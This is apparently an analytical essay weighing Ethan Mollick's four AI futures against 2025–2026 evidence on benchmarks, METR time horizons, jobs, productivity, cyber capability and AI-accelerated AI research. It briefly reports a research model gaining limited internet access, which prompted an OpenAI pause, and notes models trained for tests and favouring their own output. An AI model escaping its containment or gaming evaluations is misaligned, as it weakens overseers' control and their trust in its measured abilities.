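Mollick's claim about attention is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

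This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and advises people to presume that claims of distraction are false. But Mollick is also talking about what journalists and policymakers discuss, which an experiment with headlines can't measure. A legislature has a limited number of days in session, so one issue could still displace another there. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction and treats the effects on institutions, funding and regulators as open questions.

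*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the idea that talk of extinction distracts institutions by feeding hype and investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and companies do care about immediate harms that could damage their brands. Immediate and existential risks may not be separate, either. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day harms can make existential risks worse. If people can no longer agree on basic facts, as Mollick fears, they will find it harder to agree on what to do about a dangerous AI. This is a good reason to work on the small catastrophes he describes, but not to treat them as separate from the risk of extinction.

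### Does it take away people's agency?

The most direct reply to the agency argument is in a short review from the effective altruism community, where many people work on extinction risk. The reviewer likes the four futures and accepts that a book can't cover everything, but disagrees that talking about extinction has to make people feel powerless. The reviewer argues that it could galvanise them into working on AI safety. Mollick already urges readers to get involved in less dramatic AI issues before others decide for them, and largely the same companies are involved in those issues and in extinction risk. The reviewer compares him to someone who writes about air pollution and wildfires but leaves out climate change because it would be disempowering.

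Some evidence suggests that warnings about AI risk can galvanise people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Afterwards, 96 percent of all participants agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend, and their agreement doesn't mean they will act.

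Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, agree with Mollick about what moves the public. They wrote in November 2025 that campaigns based on existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization", partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, Mollick has chosen the better way to reach a general audience. But that wouldn't mean that talking about extinction takes away the agency people already have, since a teacher who worries about superintelligence can still redesign her assignments.

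Mollick's argument also confuses how people talk about AI with who controls it. If a few dozen executives and officials decide whether anyone builds a superintelligence, hearing less about it gives readers no power over that decision. The argument conflicts with his second chapter, where he says that AI companies have financial reasons to keep developing AI and far weaker ones to make it safe, and calls for norms that reflect "diverse voices". People can hardly help set those norms without discussing what the norms are meant to prevent.

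Ridley's best criticism is that Mollick says "we are going to decide" what AI does but leaves the question of who "we" are "largely undiscussed". The Time essay partly answers this by describing choices that managers and teachers can make. But it addresses the people who run organisations much more than those who work in them, and an employee can't decide how her employer uses the time AI saves. Armstrong (2025), in *Ethan Mollick's Co-Intelligence*, worries that Mollick's emphasis on adapting puts the burden on individuals and organisations when it should be on developers and regulators. Sakar and Nayak, who admire the book, find that it mentions corporate concentration without analysing it.

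By 2026 Mollick was giving government and workers a larger role. He asked for a policy response on jobs and told Mills that journalists should report more of what workers and managers think. When she asked whether chief executives under pressure for profits could be trusted with these choices, he said that most of those he talks to don't want pure automation. They may well be sincere, but their employees would have no way to hold them to that position.

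## Which future do events since 2024 most resemble?

Thirty months passed between *Co-Intelligence* and *Co-Existence*. At Slow Growth's rate of 10 to 20 percent a year, AI would have become 1.3 to 1.6 times as capable in that time. Mollick has since told the website Big Think that capability doubles every five to nine months, which would have made AI about 10 to 64 times as capable. These ranges are so far apart that even a crude measure should show which is closer to what happened.

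AI capability has grown roughly as fast as in Exponential Growth, but the American economy still looks much more like Slow Growth.

### What test scores can show

Most AI tests have a top score of 100 percent. One is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, a figure from ARC Prize that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The score rose 32-fold in eighteen months, but it is now so close to the maximum that it must level off whether or not AI keeps improving.

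Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, leaves more room for improvement. The best score was 8 percent when Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 74.2 percent for Fable with tools, which may account for some of the rise. Test conditions can change scores a lot. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Still, that 30-point difference is much smaller than the rise on either of the older tests.

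Scores like these rule out As Good As It Gets as a description of the past two years. They can't show how quickly AI capability doubles, because a model whose score rises from 8 to 74 percent hasn't necessarily become nine times as capable.

### METR's time horizon

The usual way around this problem is the time horizon, a measure with no maximum. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

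The horizon therefore measures difficulty. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, and its success rate on any one such task may be higher or lower than 50%. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours solved a third of the tasks near that length on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

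Mollick relies on this measure in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, where he reports that the horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4 to 17 hours by April 2026, or eight doublings. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the horizon doubled about every four and a half months, slightly faster than the range he gave Big Think. If it had grown 20 percent a year, it would have reached seven minutes.

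"And then the benchmark ran out", Mollick writes. METR had warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and his last figure is just over that limit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained the difficulty in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Mollick adds that other studies suggest a horizon of 17 weeks or more. At 40 hours a week, that would be 40 times his April figure, only six months later. Differences between the studies' methods probably explain much of the jump.

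Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also questioned the earlier part of the curve. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens Mollick's count, because three of his eight doublings lie between 4 and 32 minutes. It has little effect on the other five, which are the most recent.

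The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten to match even the fastest growth in Slow Growth's range, where capability takes nearly four years to double.

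METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

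METR's time horizon comes mainly from work that a computer can mark, which matters when comparing it with Mollick's futures. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. Mollick says in his charts post that AI has gone from terrible to superhuman at maths but remains "quite a bad long-form writer". AI capability as a whole doesn't have one doubling time, and the most impressive figures come from the fields where progress is easiest to measure.

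### Faster than most people expected

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen.

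Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most. The actual score reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September. Most forecasters thought the time horizon at 80 percent reliability would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd chose which forecasts to review and was grading some of his own. By his count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two were much too slow.

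Progress has been slower than in the boldest forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress on its numerical predictions at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later at about 75 percent. Progress is therefore somewhat slower than in a scenario that reaches The Machine God within three years, but much faster than in Slow Growth.

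Most of the same forecasters, including Todd, were right about the economy. They expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

### Work and the economy

Slow Growth predicts changed tasks and a net gain in jobs, and Exponential Growth a drastic fall in the need for human work.

Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Hiring had stalled, which fits poorly with Slow Growth's optimism about new jobs, but one weak month is far from a drastic fall in the need for workers.

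Companies have attributed few of the job losses so far to AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high if companies blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway, as Mollick suspected of Block, or too low because it leaves out people who were never hired. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI may have added more construction jobs than companies say it has eliminated elsewhere.

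Productivity is the strongest evidence against Exponential Growth in the economy. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would jump because companies would produce as much with far fewer people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of only 2.1 percent from a year earlier in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), at the low end of the range over the past two years.

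Two other figures look more like Exponential Growth, Mollick's third future. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026), and employees' pay and benefits made up only 49.6 percent of national income. This could be the first year that share falls below half since records began in 1929, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). Someone worried about Exponential Growth would expect the economy to grow while workers' share of it shrinks. But part of the growth came from spending on building AI, which happens before AI does anyone's work, and workers' share was slowly falling long before ChatGPT.

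### Hacking and companions

In Exponential Growth, AI-driven hacking also grows too quickly for institutions to handle. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much the model improved on finding flaws in practice.

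The review supports Mollick's Exponential Growth future on what AI can do, though it can't show whether attacks have multiplied. Anthropic's restriction is the kind of precaution that Slow Growth leaves time for. It delayed general access to a model of that class by about two months. In June the company launched one for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The evidence on companions is thinner. Character.AI, a companion service once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. One company's failure is a poor guide to demand, especially as a buyer has since bid for the platform and the service is due to continue. The bankruptcy does show that courts can put pressure on a companion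 business, which is closer to Slow Growth.

### Why the economy lags behind capability

So capability can follow one of Mollick's futures while the economy still resembles another. Mollick attributes this to a capability overhang, in which organisations are slow to use what AI can already do. Todd reports that AI assisted in only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, which fits this explanation but was still more than most forecasters had expected.

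The other explanation is that AI is less useful at work than its scores suggest. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Similarly, METR notes that its own tasks have clear instructions and need no background, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to roughly what a new hire or a freelancer could do in a day. An experienced employee relies on years of knowledge about the company, works with other people and often has goals that no program can score.

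The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that AI agents' ability to do freelance work is growing fast but is still low. Its Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects acceptably. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent, about twice the rate of the next best model. That sixfold improvement is well beyond anything in Slow Growth, but a client who replaced freelancers with Fable 5 would still have to reject about five projects in six. An employer has little reason to cut staff at 2.5 percent, and not much more at 15.8. A few more doublings would change that, so employment could stay stable for years and then shift quickly.

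If slow adoption is the main cause, the economy will keep changing even if AI stops improving. If the main cause is that AI still fails at most whole projects, the economic effects depend on further progress. The freelance results suggest the second cause is at least as important as the first, because slow adoption wasn't a factor in that test.

### How close is The Machine God?

In mathematics, AI has already surpassed the people who built it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd recounts that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at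 7 percent. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, as did VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

People had worked on these problems for decades, so AI's ability here is superhuman in a straightforward sense. But mathematics is unusually easy to train AI on, because a computer can check a proof. The Machine God scenario requires AI that surpasses people at almost everything, including work where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

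AI research matters more for this future, because in *Co-Intelligence* superintelligence arises when AI improves itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside study of how far this has gone. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

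Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that for AI to double the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers' work by much more than that. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

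The extrapolation requires a lot of trust in one result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors, so outsiders can't check why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up. The measured year also covers only one doubling at one company. In Cotra's own model, the process might stall because AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

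Epoch AI's tests of its own office work suggest the opposite. Hong found that no model met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November. In research, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious handicap for a system meant to improve itself without supervision.

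These results are compatible with METR's. AI can make a researcher several times faster by writing code and running experiments while the researcher still chooses the question and notices when the answer is bad. In *Co-Intelligence*, AGI comes first and then starts to improve itself. But in 2026 AI was already speeding up its own development while Mollick was calling the best public model only "almost" AGI. For now, this fits Exponential Growth, where Jain placed the flywheel. It also makes The Machine God more plausible than it was in 2024, because METR can now try to measure AI's part in improving AI.

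### Attempts to stop or slow it

Governments could still bring about As Good As It Gets by law, as Mollick acknowledged in his book. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026). Congress hasn't passed it. Even if it did, AI would stop at the level of late 2026, far above the level Mollick had in mind.

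The companies' own pauses have been short. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks in August. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days.
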